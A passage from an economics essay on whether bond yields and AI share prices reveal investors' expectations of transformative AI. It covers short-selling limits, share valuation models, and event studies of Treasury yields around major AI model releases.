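A 30-year bond is much like Jakob's machine, because anyone who expects AI within 30 years should expect the repayment to come too late. They should sell the long bonds they already own and spend the money, even if nobody else ever changes their mind. The objection therefore applies to short selling, which ties up money, but not to ordinary selling, which frees it. But without short selling, investors who expect AI can sell only the bonds they have.

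### How soon would other investors have to notice?

Short sellers profit as soon as other investors expect transformative AI and demand higher yields, even if the AI has not arrived. Jakob agrees that the bet would pay in that case, but sees no reason to assume that this will happen early enough for the trader to enjoy the profit. He describes the trade as a bet that most consumers will recognise what is coming by then and respond by saving less. If they fear for their jobs, they may save more instead.

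Chow and colleagues consider the possibility that AI kills everyone overnight, before yields can adjust. They argue that anyone who refuses the bet for this reason must believe both that the takeover would be very abrupt and that traders are bad at anticipating events. But the trade can fail under a weaker assumption, that AI arrives before other investors change their minds.

In the example, a trader who keeps switching to new 30-year bonds pays about 1% of the position a year and gains about half the position's value if the yield rises by 2.3 points. On those amounts alone, she breaks even on average if the chance of a correction is 2% a year. But her margin could also become useless to her if AI arrives first. If she sees a 50% chance of AI within ten years, that risk is about 7% a year, and on a margin of 30% it adds an expected loss of about 2% of the position a year. To break even,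 she then needs the chance of a correction to be about 6% a year, which means nearly even odds that other investors notice before AI arrives.

Chow and colleagues give examples of traders who worked out surprising things quickly. Judging by share prices, traders seem to have identified the company responsible for the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger before any official finding. The economist Armen Alchian observed that shares in lithium producers rose 461% after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, though the government had not disclosed that the bombs used lithium. In both cases the event had already happened, and shareholders could expect to benefit within months or a few years. Several critics of the essay pointed instead to early 2020, when share prices started to fall only after attentive observers had concluded that the new coronavirus would cause a pandemic.

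The delay could be much longer for an event that is decades away. *Arbitrage Chains* (Dow and Gorton, 1993) studies traders who learn about a distant event but can hold an investment for only a limited time. Such a trader buys on good news only if another informed trader is likely to have pushed up the price by the time she must sell. That second trader needs a third, and the chain has to continue until the event. If the chain is likely to break, traders don't trade on what they know until the event is close enough, and the price is wrong in the meantime.

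This is a more realistic version of Jakob's argument. It requires only that each trader doubts whether the next will arrive in time, even if the profit would still be worth something. It also suggests that long yields could start to rise when AI seemed only a few years away. An ordinary 30-year yield would then be weak evidence about the 2040s and somewhat better evidence about the next few years.

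### Why well-informed traders may keep their bets small

A trader who is confident of an eventual correction still has to survive until it comes. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, show how this can keep a price wrong even when the asset itself carries no risk. In their model, two assets pay identical dividends. One always has the same price, but the price of the other depends partly on "noise traders", who act on mistaken beliefs. Rational investors know that the assets are equally valuable, but they must sell after one period, and by then the noise traders may be even more mistaken. Their holding of the second asset is:

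expected gain / (2γ × variance of next period's price)

Here γ (gamma) measures how much investors dislike risk. If the typical price swing doubles, the variance quadruples and the holding falls by three-quarters.

Long bond prices swing widely. The annual average of the 30-year TIPS yield typically changes by half a point from one year to the next, enough to move the price of the bond in the example by about 15%. Even if the trader sees a 10% chance of a correction each year, her average gain after carrying costs is only about 4% of the position a year. De Long and colleagues also assume that investors have short horizons. That assumption fits especially well here, because people who expect AI within a few years do not think they have time to wait for a loss to reverse.

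Professional traders face a further difficulty because they mostly invest other people's money. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models clients who cannot judge a fund manager's strategy and so go by recent results. In its numerical example, an asset is really worth 1, but pessimistic investors would drive its price down to 0.70. Specialist funds spend 0.20 on it and raise the price to 0.90. The pessimism then deepens and the price falls to 0.76. Clients see a loss and withdraw money, which leaves the funds with 0.16 and forces them to sell some of the asset when its price is furthest below its real value.

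A fund betting against long bonds would lose money if a recession pushed yields down. Its manager might be as sure about AI as before, but clients would see only that an odd theory had lost them money.

Defenders of the bond-market argument can point out that Shleifer and Vishny name the bond market as one of the places where professional arbitrage is most common. Arbitrage is common there because payments on bonds are almost certain, so traders can calculate whether one bond is cheap compared with another and expect the gap to close. An investor betting on AI expects long-term real yields in general to rise, and so has no similar but correctly priced bond to buy against the one sold. Shleifer and Vishny also expect arbitrageurs, whose reputations depend on the next year or two, to avoid investments whose uncertainty is large and slow to resolve, and a bet on what AI will do in the 2040s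 is an extreme example.

These theories explain how a mispricing could last, but they do not show that long yields are mispriced. Traders would also leave the bonds alone if they simply thought transformative AI was far off.

### Borrowing to spend now

Someone who expects transformative AI soon can benefit from borrowing even if other investors never agree and the market never corrects. In an example from Chow and colleagues, a person sees a 50% chance of human extinction next year and can borrow $10 at a real rate of zero. She expects to repay $5 on average, and borrowing remains attractive until the rate reaches 100%.

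A short sale also provides money now in return for a payment later, but the broker holds the proceeds. If the trader could spend them, the short sale would amount to borrowing at the Treasury's interest rate, and Jakob's objection would not apply.

Actual loans have less generous terms. Someone who borrows $100,000 at a real rate of 3% owes about $246,000 after 30 years. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will make the repayment irrelevant, the loan effectively costs her half as much. At a rate of 5.3%, however, she would owe about $490,000, which cancels the advantage. A household that pays 2.3 points more than the Treasury therefore gains nothing from this belief. Most long loans also require repayments from the first month, so the borrower may have repaid much of the debt by the time AI arrives.

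Chow and colleagues propose "impatient philanthropy", in which philanthropists borrow to pay for AI safety research. This partly answers Jakob's point about billionaires, because a foundation can usefully spend far more than a household can consume. The loans would still have little effect on interest rates unless foundations borrowed on the scale of governments.

### How much money is behind short timelines?

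No one has measured how much wealth belongs to people who expect transformative AI soon. In the discussion of the 2023 essay, one commenter guessed that investors with less than $1 trillion chose their investments on the view that AGI would arrive by the 2030s. If they were certain that money would lose its value within 30 years, and everyone else gave this no chance, their effect would depend on how much other wealth they were up against:

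| Other wealth that matters | Share held by believers | Rise in 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| World balance sheets, $500 trillion | 0.2% | less than 0.01 points |
| Privately held Treasury bonds in 2023, $17 trillion | 6% | 0.2 points |

The calculation treats yields as a wealth-weighted average of investors' beliefs, which is only a crude approximation. Short selling could increase the effect, because with a 30% margin requirement, $1 trillion would support $3.3 trillion of sales. But few investors would put all their wealth into one trade, and if these investors used a tenth of theirs, the sales would come to about 2% of the Treasury market. Many of them also prefer to buy AI shares, which they expect to earn more.

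Chow and colleagues argued in the same discussion that market efficiency depends on the incentives of the best-informed traders, not on agreement among investors. Another commenter asked how prices could reflect a belief that most wealthy investors reject, since those investors would gladly buy whatever the minority sold. Elsewhere, Chow and colleagues noted that prices can change with little trading. If public news convinced most bondholders that AI was near, they would all demand higher yields at once, and no one would have to sell short. But that example involves a widely held belief, and the commenter was asking about a minority view.

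The $1 trillion that Chow and colleagues say is at stake is what holders of long-term Treasury bonds would lose if yields rose by three percentage points, not the profit available to traders. Chow and colleagues multiply the $17 trillion of privately held Treasury bonds by an average duration of four years and the three-point rise, which gives a fall in value of about $2 trillion, then count only the part from maturities beyond ten years. To gain as much, traders would first have to sell short an amount equal to the entire long end of the market, and yields would rise long before they finished.

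### Whose beliefs the yield measures

If few people who expect transformative AI bet against long bonds, yields mostly reflect the beliefs of bondholders. Jakob compares interest rates to a poll of upper-middle-class consumers in the United States and Europe. This comparison leaves out the insurers, pension funds and foreign governments that buy much of the long-term debt, often to match future payments or hold reserves rather than to act on a view about growth.

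One critic of the 2023 essay suspected that many professional investors have no view about transformative AI. A commenter on an appendix by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested that this is because firms reward analysts for finding shares that will rise, but nobody pays them to work out whether the risk of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide whether to spend their savings. If so, the market could price shares efficiently but not long-term interest rates.

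Ordinary yields are still some evidence about what most investors believe, though θ and the yield without AI are uncertain. They are much weaker evidence about what the few investors who have studied the question believe, because those investors have good reasons to put their money elsewhere. Treating the yield as a forecast of AI is even less justified, since many of the people whose trades set it may never have tried to forecast AI.

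## Why AI shares can be expensive while bond yields look ordinary

People who expect a lot from AI can buy shares in AI companies instead of betting against long bonds. By the start of 2026, enough investors had done so to make many of those shares expensive, while the 30-year real yield was only about 2.6%. The same beliefs about AI can affect share and bond prices very differently, because a share pays more if one particular company does well, whereas a safe bond pays the same amount whatever happens.

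### Share prices and real yields in late 2026

Analysts often divide a share's price by the profit per share they expect over the next 12 months. This forward price-to-earnings ratio fell sharply for AI companies during 2026. The table also shows the ratio for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

| | Earlier | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 25 (start of 2026) | 9.8 |
| Alphabet | 28 (start of 2026) | about 18 |
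| AMD | 44 (end of September) | 25 |
| S&P 500 | 20.1 (1 October) | 17.6 |
| 30-year real yield | 2.58% (December 2025) | 3.28% (2 December) |

The company figures come from Mint's *AI stocks look cheap, but skeptics say it's a mirage*, and the index figures from HeadTopics' *S&P 500 November Performance and Analyst Targets*. The index's ten-year average is 19.1, according to finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Looks Cheaper Than It Has in Over 3 Years* (2026). On 5 November the technology sector had a lower ratio than the whole index for the first time since 2017, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Trades at Valuation Discount* (2026).

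By this measure, AI shares were no longer especially expensive. But the ratios depend on profit forecasts, which are unusually high. Analysts expect the index's profits to grow by 37.3% in 2026 and 16.5% in 2027. Andy Chen, in *S&P 500 Pulls Back Over 10% From High in Brief Technical Correction*, reports HSBC's estimate that two chip companies, Nvidia and Micron, will provide about half of the increase in 2027. HSBC also calculates that the medium-term profit growth implied by share prices fell from 16% a year in mid-2025 to about 7%, close to its ten-year average.

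### How a share price combines profits, interest and risk

If a company pays its shareholders D next year and the payments then grow at a constant rate g, its price is:

P = D / (r + π − g)

Here r is the safe real rate and π is the risk premium, the extra return investors want because profits are uncertain. If r is 3%, π is 5% and g is 4%, the share costs 25 times next year's payment. If investors raise their growth forecast to 5% for this company alone, the price rises to about 33 times the payment. The safe rate stays the same, because one company hardly affects anyone's consumption.

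Faster growth across the whole economy raises the safe rate too. If consumption and profits both grow one percentage point faster, the safe rate rises by θ points:

| θ | New safe rate | New price, as a multiple of next year's payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 28.6 |
| 1 | 4% | 25 |
| 2 | 5% | 20 |

An expected boom therefore raises share prices in general if θ is below 1 and lowers them if θ is above 1. The academic draft by Chow and colleagues reverses this condition, but correctly gives the example that good news about growth would make share prices fall steeply if θ were 10. An extinction hazard of 1% a year also lowers the price to 20 times the payment, because it adds one percentage point to the safe rate without raising profits.

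The risk premium matters just as much. If it rose from 5% to 8%, the price would fall from 25 to about 14 times the payment. Unequal gains that raise the equity premium, as in Maresca's 2026 model, would therefore make shares cheaper relative to profits.

### Large profits in a small part of the economy

The simplest explanation for both markets would be that investors expect AI to make a few companies very profitable without changing the economy much. For example, if they expected AI companies to earn an extra $1 trillion a year from 2036, those earnings would be worth $20 trillion in 2036 at 20 times profits. That is about $9 trillion today if investors require a return of 8% a year.

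The effect on bonds would be small. In an economy about the size of America's, producing $32 trillion a year and growing by 2%, an extra $1 trillion would be only 2.6% of output by 2036. Even if all of it were new output, growth would be a quarter of a percentage point faster, which would add a quarter of a point to the 10-year real yield with θ at 1. Some of the profits would probably come at the expense of other companies or workers, making the effect smaller.

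This explanation largely leaves open whether investors expect AGI. They may see AI as an ordinary profitable technology, or they may expect AGI but agree with the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, who thought that even AI able to surpass people at most tasks would raise growth only to about 3.5%.

### A small chance of a very large boom

Investors may instead give transformative AI a small probability, which affects share prices far more than bond prices. For example, they might see a 10% chance of the boom from earlier examples, with growth of 30% in the last ten of the next 30 years. This example considers only the profit that an AI company will pay out in year 30.

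In the boom, the economy is by then 16 times as large as it would otherwise have been. If the company also earns a share of the economy ten times as large, its profit is about 164 times as large. With θ at 1, an extra dollar is worth only a sixteenth as much to investors in the boom, so they value that profit at ten times the ordinary one. Averaging over the two futures gives:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

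The expectation of a boom raises the value of the claim on the company's profit by 90%, but it lowers the price of a 30-year bond by 9%, which adds only a third of a percentage point to the bond's yield.

| θ | Claim on the AI company's profit | Claim on profits that grow with the economy | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | +333% | +24% | +0.27 points |
| 1 | +90% | no change | +0.33 points |
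| 2 | −4% | −9% | +0.35 points |

The price of a whole share would move less, because it also reflects profits from the years before the boom. The explanation depends heavily on θ. If θ is 2, the claim loses value even though the company's profit in the boom is enormous, because investors are already so rich by then that they have little use for more money.

If θ is near 1 or lower, expensive AI shares and ordinary yields are both consistent with a 10% chance of transformative AI. But they do not show that investors believe there is such a chance, because a company whose profits were certain to be 90% higher for ordinary reasons would be worth just as much.

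### Shares as insurance against AI

Some investors may buy AI shares because they fear what AI could do to their income. Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models an investor who could lose much of her income to AI and wants to own something that pays off if that happens.

In the main example, each year brings a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden improvement in AI that raises total consumption by 50%. The investor's share of the total halves, so she consumes 25% less. AI companies' share of all dividends jumps from 15% to 32%, and the amount they pay more than triples. With a θ of 4, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to her after the singularity. AI shares therefore pay the most when she most needs the money.

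| Annual chance of a singularity | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares | Change in safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | −0.2 points |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | −1.2 points |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | −2.4 points |

Chen does not report the changes in the last column, but they follow from the model's formulas. The formulas also give a safe rate above 10% in every row, far higher than actual rates, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

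AI shares provide only partial insurance, because the investor cannot buy founders' private stakes or shares in companies that do not exist yet. If she could, most of the gap between the prices of AI shares and other shares would disappear. The gap also narrows if a singularity might kill everyone, since nobody would be left to collect the insurance. If the annual chance of a singularity is 1% and a fifth of singularities cause extinction, AI shares cost 1.7 times as much as other shares relative to dividends, instead of twice as much.

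AI agents wrote most of the paper from an outline by Chen. Chen warns that its result on whether households would block AI development is incorrect as stated, but the calculation of share prices does not depend on that result.

If this explanation is right, it seriously weakens the bond-market argument. A 1% annual chance adds up to a 26% chance over 30 years, so investors could take AI very seriously while their fear of it kept bond yields low. However, the singularity in the example is much smaller than transformative AI, and the people who most need the insurance often have little money to invest. Wealthier investors, who have more influence on share prices, may expect to gain from AI. The technology sector's low price-to-earnings ratio in November 2026 is also hard to reconcile with a model in which AI shares always cost more than others, although the model compares prices with dividends,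 not forecast profits.

### Shares that are simply too expensive

Investors may also have mispriced AI shares. In that case, the share prices would be poor evidence about AI and would give no reason to distrust the bond market.

Mint describes investors who doubt the profit forecasts and compare the boom to the dot-com bubble. Chip makers' profits come largely from the technology companies building data centres. In 2026 those companies began to spend more cash than their businesses brought in, and their borrowing costs rose. If they cut back, the forecasts that make chip shares look cheap would be far too high.

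Share prices suggest that buyers already doubt how long the boom will last. If investors require a return of 8%, a company that pays out all its profits and never grows is worth 12.5 times its annual profit. Nvidia's ratio of 9.8 would then imply that, after the coming year, its profits will shrink by about 2% a year. Overpricing therefore explains the higher prices of 2025 better than it explains those of November 2026.

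### What investment in AI implies about growth

Companies also reveal their expectations through their investment. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to estimate how much growth would justify it. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and were on course for about $755 billion in 2026. The paper estimates $1,090 billion for 2027, although none of the companies had published a forecast for that year.

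The calculation assumes that the investment will at least pay for itself. In the model, a company wants capital in proportion to its productivity, so a surge in investment implies that productivity has jumped. AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, which means that the $155 billion spent in 2022 would just maintain a stock of $620 billion. The five companies are expected to invest $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. Allowing for wear and tear, the required jump in productivity is:

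(2,452 / 620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 2.7

AI-sector productivity would therefore have to become 2.7 times as high. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. This gives three scenarios:

| Scenario | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate: no further jump | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative: one more | 50% | 20% | 19% |
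| Singularity: two more | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The estimate for the years after 2030 is based on share prices. In May 2026 the dividends on the S&P 500 came to 1.06% of its price, and the 30-year real yield was 2.7%. Adding an assumed equity premium of 5% to that yield gives a required return of about 8%, so dividends would have to grow by about 7% a year to justify the price. In the model, this growth rate corresponds to a 4% annual chance of another productivity jump.

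Even with expected growth of 7%, the safe rate in the model rises by only about half a percentage point when risk aversion is 3 and θ, a separate feature of people's preferences, is 1. This is because the extra growth comes in rare leaps. Once AI dominates the economy, there is a 4% chance each year that consumption will nearly double, which adds about 3.7 percentage points to average growth. If that extra growth were certain, the safe rate would rise by the same amount. But no leap occurs in 24 years out of 25, and cautious investors value a safe bond mainly for those years. The equity premium rises by about 3 points because shares do best when people are already rich.

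Faster growth would also make government debt safer, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that this could make Treasury yields rise by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points less than the safe rate. AI share prices and bond yields could therefore be almost completely consistent after 2030.

The growth expected before 2030 is harder to reconcile with bond prices. If consumption rose in line with GDP in the three scenarios and θ were 1, their average would add about 2 percentage points to the 10-year real yield and 0.7 to the 30-year. The 10-year real yield was 2.91% in December 2026, so without AI it would have been only about 0.9%. That is possible, but central banks had been raising rates to fight inflation, which makes such a low yield less likely.

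Bondholders may reject the assumption of further jumps. Investment data support only the first jump, which adds about 5% to GDP by 2030 and would raise the 10-year yield by roughly half a point. The 50% chances come from an assumption of maximum uncertainty, not from spending. The long-run figure of 7% also depends on the assumed equity premium. With a premium of 3%, the same calculation gives less than 5%. Share buybacks can also raise dividends per share without faster economic growth.

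Even the first jump may exist only in managers' plans. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be too optimistic, or that each company may be investing to win a market they cannot all win. When they repeat the calculation assuming that each company expects to be the sole survivor, the required jump still ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. The calculation shows that the companies need large productivity gains to justify their spending, but it doesn't show whether those gains will come.

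### Are bonds a better measure than shares?

In an appendix to their 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call it "simply futile" to infer expectations about AI from share prices, and give four reasons:

- Unaligned AI would make shares worthless, so fear of it could cancel out hopes of high profits.
- AI companies might not keep the profits even if AI were aligned. They might have promised to give some away, or a government might seize them.
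- The company that develops transformative AI might not be listed on a stock exchange.
- Faster growth would raise interest rates as well as profits, so its effect on share prices is unclear.

The third reason is somewhat weaker now. Mint reports that Anthropic completed the largest stock-market flotation ever in 2026, and a commenter on the appendix had already noted that the main chip makers were public companies. The second reason remains important because investors could be confident of a boom but pay little for AI shares if they expected governments to take the profits.

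The same commenter answered the fourth reason by proposing to compare chip shares with the rest of the market. Higher interest rates lower the prices of both, so the comparison removes much of their effect. It can also help with the first reason. Andrews and Farboodi show that the price ratio of two assets that pay out at the same time does not depend on the chance that money will be worthless by then, so comparing one share with another largely removes the effect of extinction risk.

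What remains measures how well investors expect AI companies to do compared with other companies. It helps in judging who will profit from AI, but it reveals little about how fast the economy will grow and nothing about the risk of extinction. Bond yields are a better measure of both, provided investors think rapid growth or extinction is likely. When investors see only a small chance of a boom, yields hardly move, and a change in AI share prices may be the only visible sign, though an ambiguous one.

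Another commenter on the appendix by Chow and colleagues noted that nobody can observe what Nvidia would be worth if investors expected no AI boom. Nobody can observe what bond yields would be without AI either, but plausible estimates differ by only two or three percentage points, while the highest estimate of Nvidia's value without a boom could be several times the lowest.

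## How bond yields have moved around AI model releases

Nobody knows what bond yields would be if investors expected nothing from AI, but economists don't need to know this to measure how news about AI changes yields. Suppose the 30-year real yield is 2.5% three weeks before an AI model's release and 2.4% three weeks after. If the yield without AI would have stayed the same over those six weeks, whether at 1% or 3%, then news about AI lowered the actual yield by 0.1 percentage points.

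Other news, such as inflation figures and central bank decisions, also moves yields every week. Over many releases, this news should push yields up about as often as down, so the average change should mostly reflect AI. Economists call this method an event study. It shows how investors revised their expectations, but not what they expected beforehand.

### Thirty releases

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi study 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model. The dates fall between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025, with 16 of them in 2025. These four companies' models appeared most often near the top of the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers.

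On average, Treasury yields fell around AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. TIPS yields also fell. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a single payment due in 30 years by about 3%, which is a large move for a bond whose payments have no direct connection to AI.

To test whether chance could explain the falls, Andrews and Farboodi measured the change in yields over two windows, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, and from 30 before to 30 after. They then drew 5,000 sets of random "placebo" dates, each with the same number of dates per calendar year as the real list, and repeated the calculation for every set. If few placebo sets show a change as extreme as the real one, chance is a poor explanation.

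The second test keeps the real release dates but shifts the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. Unlike the test with random dates, it remains valid if one company's release prompts rivals to release theirs sooner. But it needs many months of data after each release, so it uses only 22 of the 30.

Both tests cover seven maturities of Treasury bonds and five of TIPS. If the twelve results in each test were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level by luck. The actual chance is lower because yields at different maturities move together, but Andrews and Farboodi still correct for it by comparing the most extreme real result with the most extreme result in each placebo set.

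The table gives the corrected p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news about AI progress | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
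| 13 with bad news about AI progress | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

After the correction, only one of the four results for all 30 releases is significant at the 5% level, compared with three of the four for the 17 releases with good news. Testing two windows and reporting the better one also raises the chance of a false positive, so Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller p-value. With random dates, the doubled p-value is 0.078 for all releases and 0.014 for the 17 with good news. With shifted yields, it is 0.16 and 0.06. The evidence that yields fell around good news is therefore fairly strong, while the evidence for releases in general is borderline.

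### Yields fell when forecasters expected AGI sooner

Andrews and Farboodi classified the releases using Metaculus forecasts of when the first general AI will arrive. To count as general AI, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on several tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around the dates of 17 releases and later around the dates of 13. Most of the fall in yields came around the releases where the forecast moved earlier. Yield changes around the other 13 were smaller and well within the range that random dates produce.

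A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not prove that the groups differ, so a better test uses the size of each change. Andrews and Farboodi ranked all 30 releases by the change in the forecast and by the change in yields, and compared the rankings. Over the 15-day window, yields tended to fall more around releases where the forecast date moved earlier by more. The correlation for 10-year TIPS was 0.61, and the corrected p-value across all maturities was 0.003. Over the 30-day window, the correlation was 0.22 and the corrected p-value was 0.441. A weaker result is unsurprising because the longer window includes twice as many days of unrelated news, but the clearest link between AI forecasts and yields depends on the shorter window.

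Yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news, which is also odd. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good-news releases and 0.5 points around the 13 bad-news ones, so even the disappointing models made forecasters slightly more confident. However, the probability had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further. Nearly all of these changes come from releases in 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about the other 23 releases.

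Around the 17 releases, TIPS yields fell most at short maturities, which is also hard to explain by changes in beliefs about the distant future. A two-year real yield depends mainly on expected central bank policy, and hardly at all on whether AI will transform the economy in the 2040s. But long-term forward rates also fell, so changes in expected monetary policy over the next few years cannot explain all of the movement.

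### The Treasury-to-TIPS price ratio

Yields could have fallen because investors saw less danger of extinction, or a smaller chance of a "post-scarcity" economy in which money is useless. Andrews and Farboodi test whether such a change in beliefs could fully explain the fall by comparing the prices of two bonds that pay out on the same day.

If an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS each make one payment in 20 years and yield 5% and 2.5%, a promise of $100 costs $37.69 from the Treasury bond and $61.03 from the TIPS, a ratio of 0.62. If these prices reflect a 10% chance that extinction or post-scarcity will make money worthless by then, and investors stop believing in that danger, both prices rise by a ninth, to $41.88 and $67.81. The ratio is still 0.62, because a change in the probability of either outcome affects both prices in the same proportion.

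Around the 30 releases, long-term Treasury bonds rose in price relative to TIPS. The rise was marginally significant at a nine-year maturity and more significant at longer ones. Something besides the chance of an extreme outcome must therefore have changed, and Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors may have lowered their forecasts of long-run inflation.

Lower expected inflation would explain why ordinary Treasury yields fell by more than TIPS yields, but not why TIPS yields fell at all. The fall in TIPS yields could still come entirely from a lower probability of extinction or post-scarcity. The ratio can also change if one kind of bond becomes easier to sell than the other.

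### What the falls imply in a simple model

Andrews and Farboodi also use a version of the Ramsey rule to estimate how much investors' beliefs would have to change. They examine TIPS forward rates for years 11 to 20, assuming that any long-run effect of AI on growth will have begun by then. In their model, a forward rate can fall for any of these reasons:

- Investors expect slower growth.
- They see a smaller annual probability of an outcome that makes money worthless.
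- They become less certain about long-run growth.

Greater uncertainty about long-run growth should lower forward rates more at longer horizons, because an error in the growth rate compounds over time. Andrews and Farboodi instead found that forward rates fell by about the same amount at all horizons, 0.098 percentage points more per release than on other dates. This is equally consistent with a fall of 0.049 points in expected annual growth (with θ at 2), a fall of 0.098 points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome, or some mixture of the two.

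Each of these changes is small, but over the 30 releases they add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected annual growth, or 2.93 points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome. If the changes reflect growth expectations, someone who expected long-run growth of 2% before ChatGPT would have expected only about 0.5% by the end of 2025. If they reflect the probability of an extreme outcome, investors in November 2022 must have put that probability at 2.93% a year or more, or at least a 45% chance over 20 years. They would then have become steadily less worried, or less hopeful, during three years of rapid progress in AI.

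Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that their estimates may seem surprisingly large and that some of the model's assumptions are implausible. The model treats the economy as a single household with complete insurance. It also assumes that growth and the date of an extreme outcome are independent, although more capable AI might well bring both faster growth and an earlier date. Andrews and Farboodi therefore mention other explanations, in which good news about AI lowers yields without lowering expected growth. Yields could fall because the gains from AI are unequal, as in Maresca's 2026 model, or because the rich save more, as in Caballero's. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* proposes that investors expect AI to improve the government's finances.

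Andrews and Farboodi's interpretation has changed more than their finding. In the September 2025 version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, they emphasised lower expected growth and a smaller chance of extreme outcomes. A Marginal Revolution post introduced the abstract by answering the paper's title, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, with "No". In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because AI releases move the prices of bonds that have nothing to do with AI. Falling yields are compatible with both conclusions, since an investor who becomes less hopeful about AI must have given it some weight before.

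### The cumulative effect

The 30-year TIPS yield rose by more than a percentage point between January 2023 and December 2025. If AI releases lowered long-term real rates by almost three percentage points during those years, other factors must have raised them by about four. It seems more likely that some of the effect faded after the windows closed, or that the estimates are too high.

Much shorter windows give a much smaller total. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four estimates of the neutral rate over the three days around each AI event. These estimates, derived from TIPS prices, measure the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, excluding the term premium. Across the events in the first half of the decade, they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, roughly a tenth of what the simple model implies for forward rates. The measures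 differ, but the smaller total suggests that most of the movement Andrews and Farboodi found happened more than a day or two away from the release.

A steady series of falls is also hard to reconcile with an efficient market. If investors form reasonable expectations, new models should be better than expected about as often as worse. If releases regularly lowered yields, traders could profit by buying long bonds beforehand. The pattern could last for a few years if AI progress kept surprising people in the same direction, but traders should eventually have noticed it.

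### Yields rose around open-weight models

Andrews and Farboodi's main list contains only "closed" models, which developers keep on their own computers. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical weights that make them up so that anyone can download, modify and run them. These include versions of Meta's Llama and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. His list contains 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases from November 2022 to August 2025.

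The table gives his estimates of the change in Treasury yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, in percentage points, with p-values in brackets.

| Maturity | Closed models | Open-weight models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −0.098 (0.07) | −0.045 (0.50) | 0.053 (0.53) |
| 10 years | −0.195 (below 0.01) | +0.128 (0.07) | 0.323 (below 0.01) |
| 30 years | −0.176 (0.01) | +0.128 (0.06) | 0.304 (below 0.01) |

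Long-term yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open-weight ones. The two effects roughly cancel, so the average change for all 47 models is close to zero. Yields on 30-year TIPS moved in the same directions, but only about half to two-thirds as much. The fall around closed models and the difference between the two groups hold up in most of Björkegren's checks, but the rise around open-weight models is sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend.

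Björkegren suggests several possible reasons. Open-weight models let many more companies build their own AI systems, which they may need to borrow to do. Investors may also expect open-weight models to spread the benefits of AI more widely, or to create greater risks. But the underlying technology is much the same in both groups, and he accepts that the pattern may have another cause.

Björkegren also divided the releases by the quality of the model, its distance from the best model available, the change in the Metaculus forecast and, for open-weight models, whether the developer was Chinese. None of these mattered consistently. The Metaculus result appears to contradict Andrews and Farboodi, whose best evidence depends on dividing releases by the change in that forecast. The disagreement may come from combining open-weight and closed models, which push yields in opposite directions. Among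 closed models alone, Björkegren's estimates also show yields falling more when forecasters came to expect AGI sooner, but they are extremely imprecise.

Andrews and Farboodi also tested a longer list that added 14 releases of open-weight models by Meta and DeepSeek. Yields still fell around good news, but the result was less statistically significant.

### Few events and overlapping windows

The sample is small, with only 30 releases, and their windows overlap. The longer window covers 61 trading days, so in 2025 an average trading day fell within almost four windows. This leaves few days outside any window for comparison, and a single fall in yields can count as a response to several models. Both studies deal with this by treating each day's change as the sum of contributions from every nearby release. This works only if effects add together and every release has the same effect, which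 is unlikely when the list includes both GPT-4 and Grok 4.1.

One unrelated event could also distort the average. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi repeated their analysis, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three releases in turn. Yields still fell around good news every time, but the fall was not statistically significant without some sets of two or three. Yields also still fell after allowing for economic surprises, share-price volatility and the tone of the news. At long maturities, the fall was still significant when the placebo dates came only from days with important scheduled events, such as Federal Reserve meetings or inflation reports.

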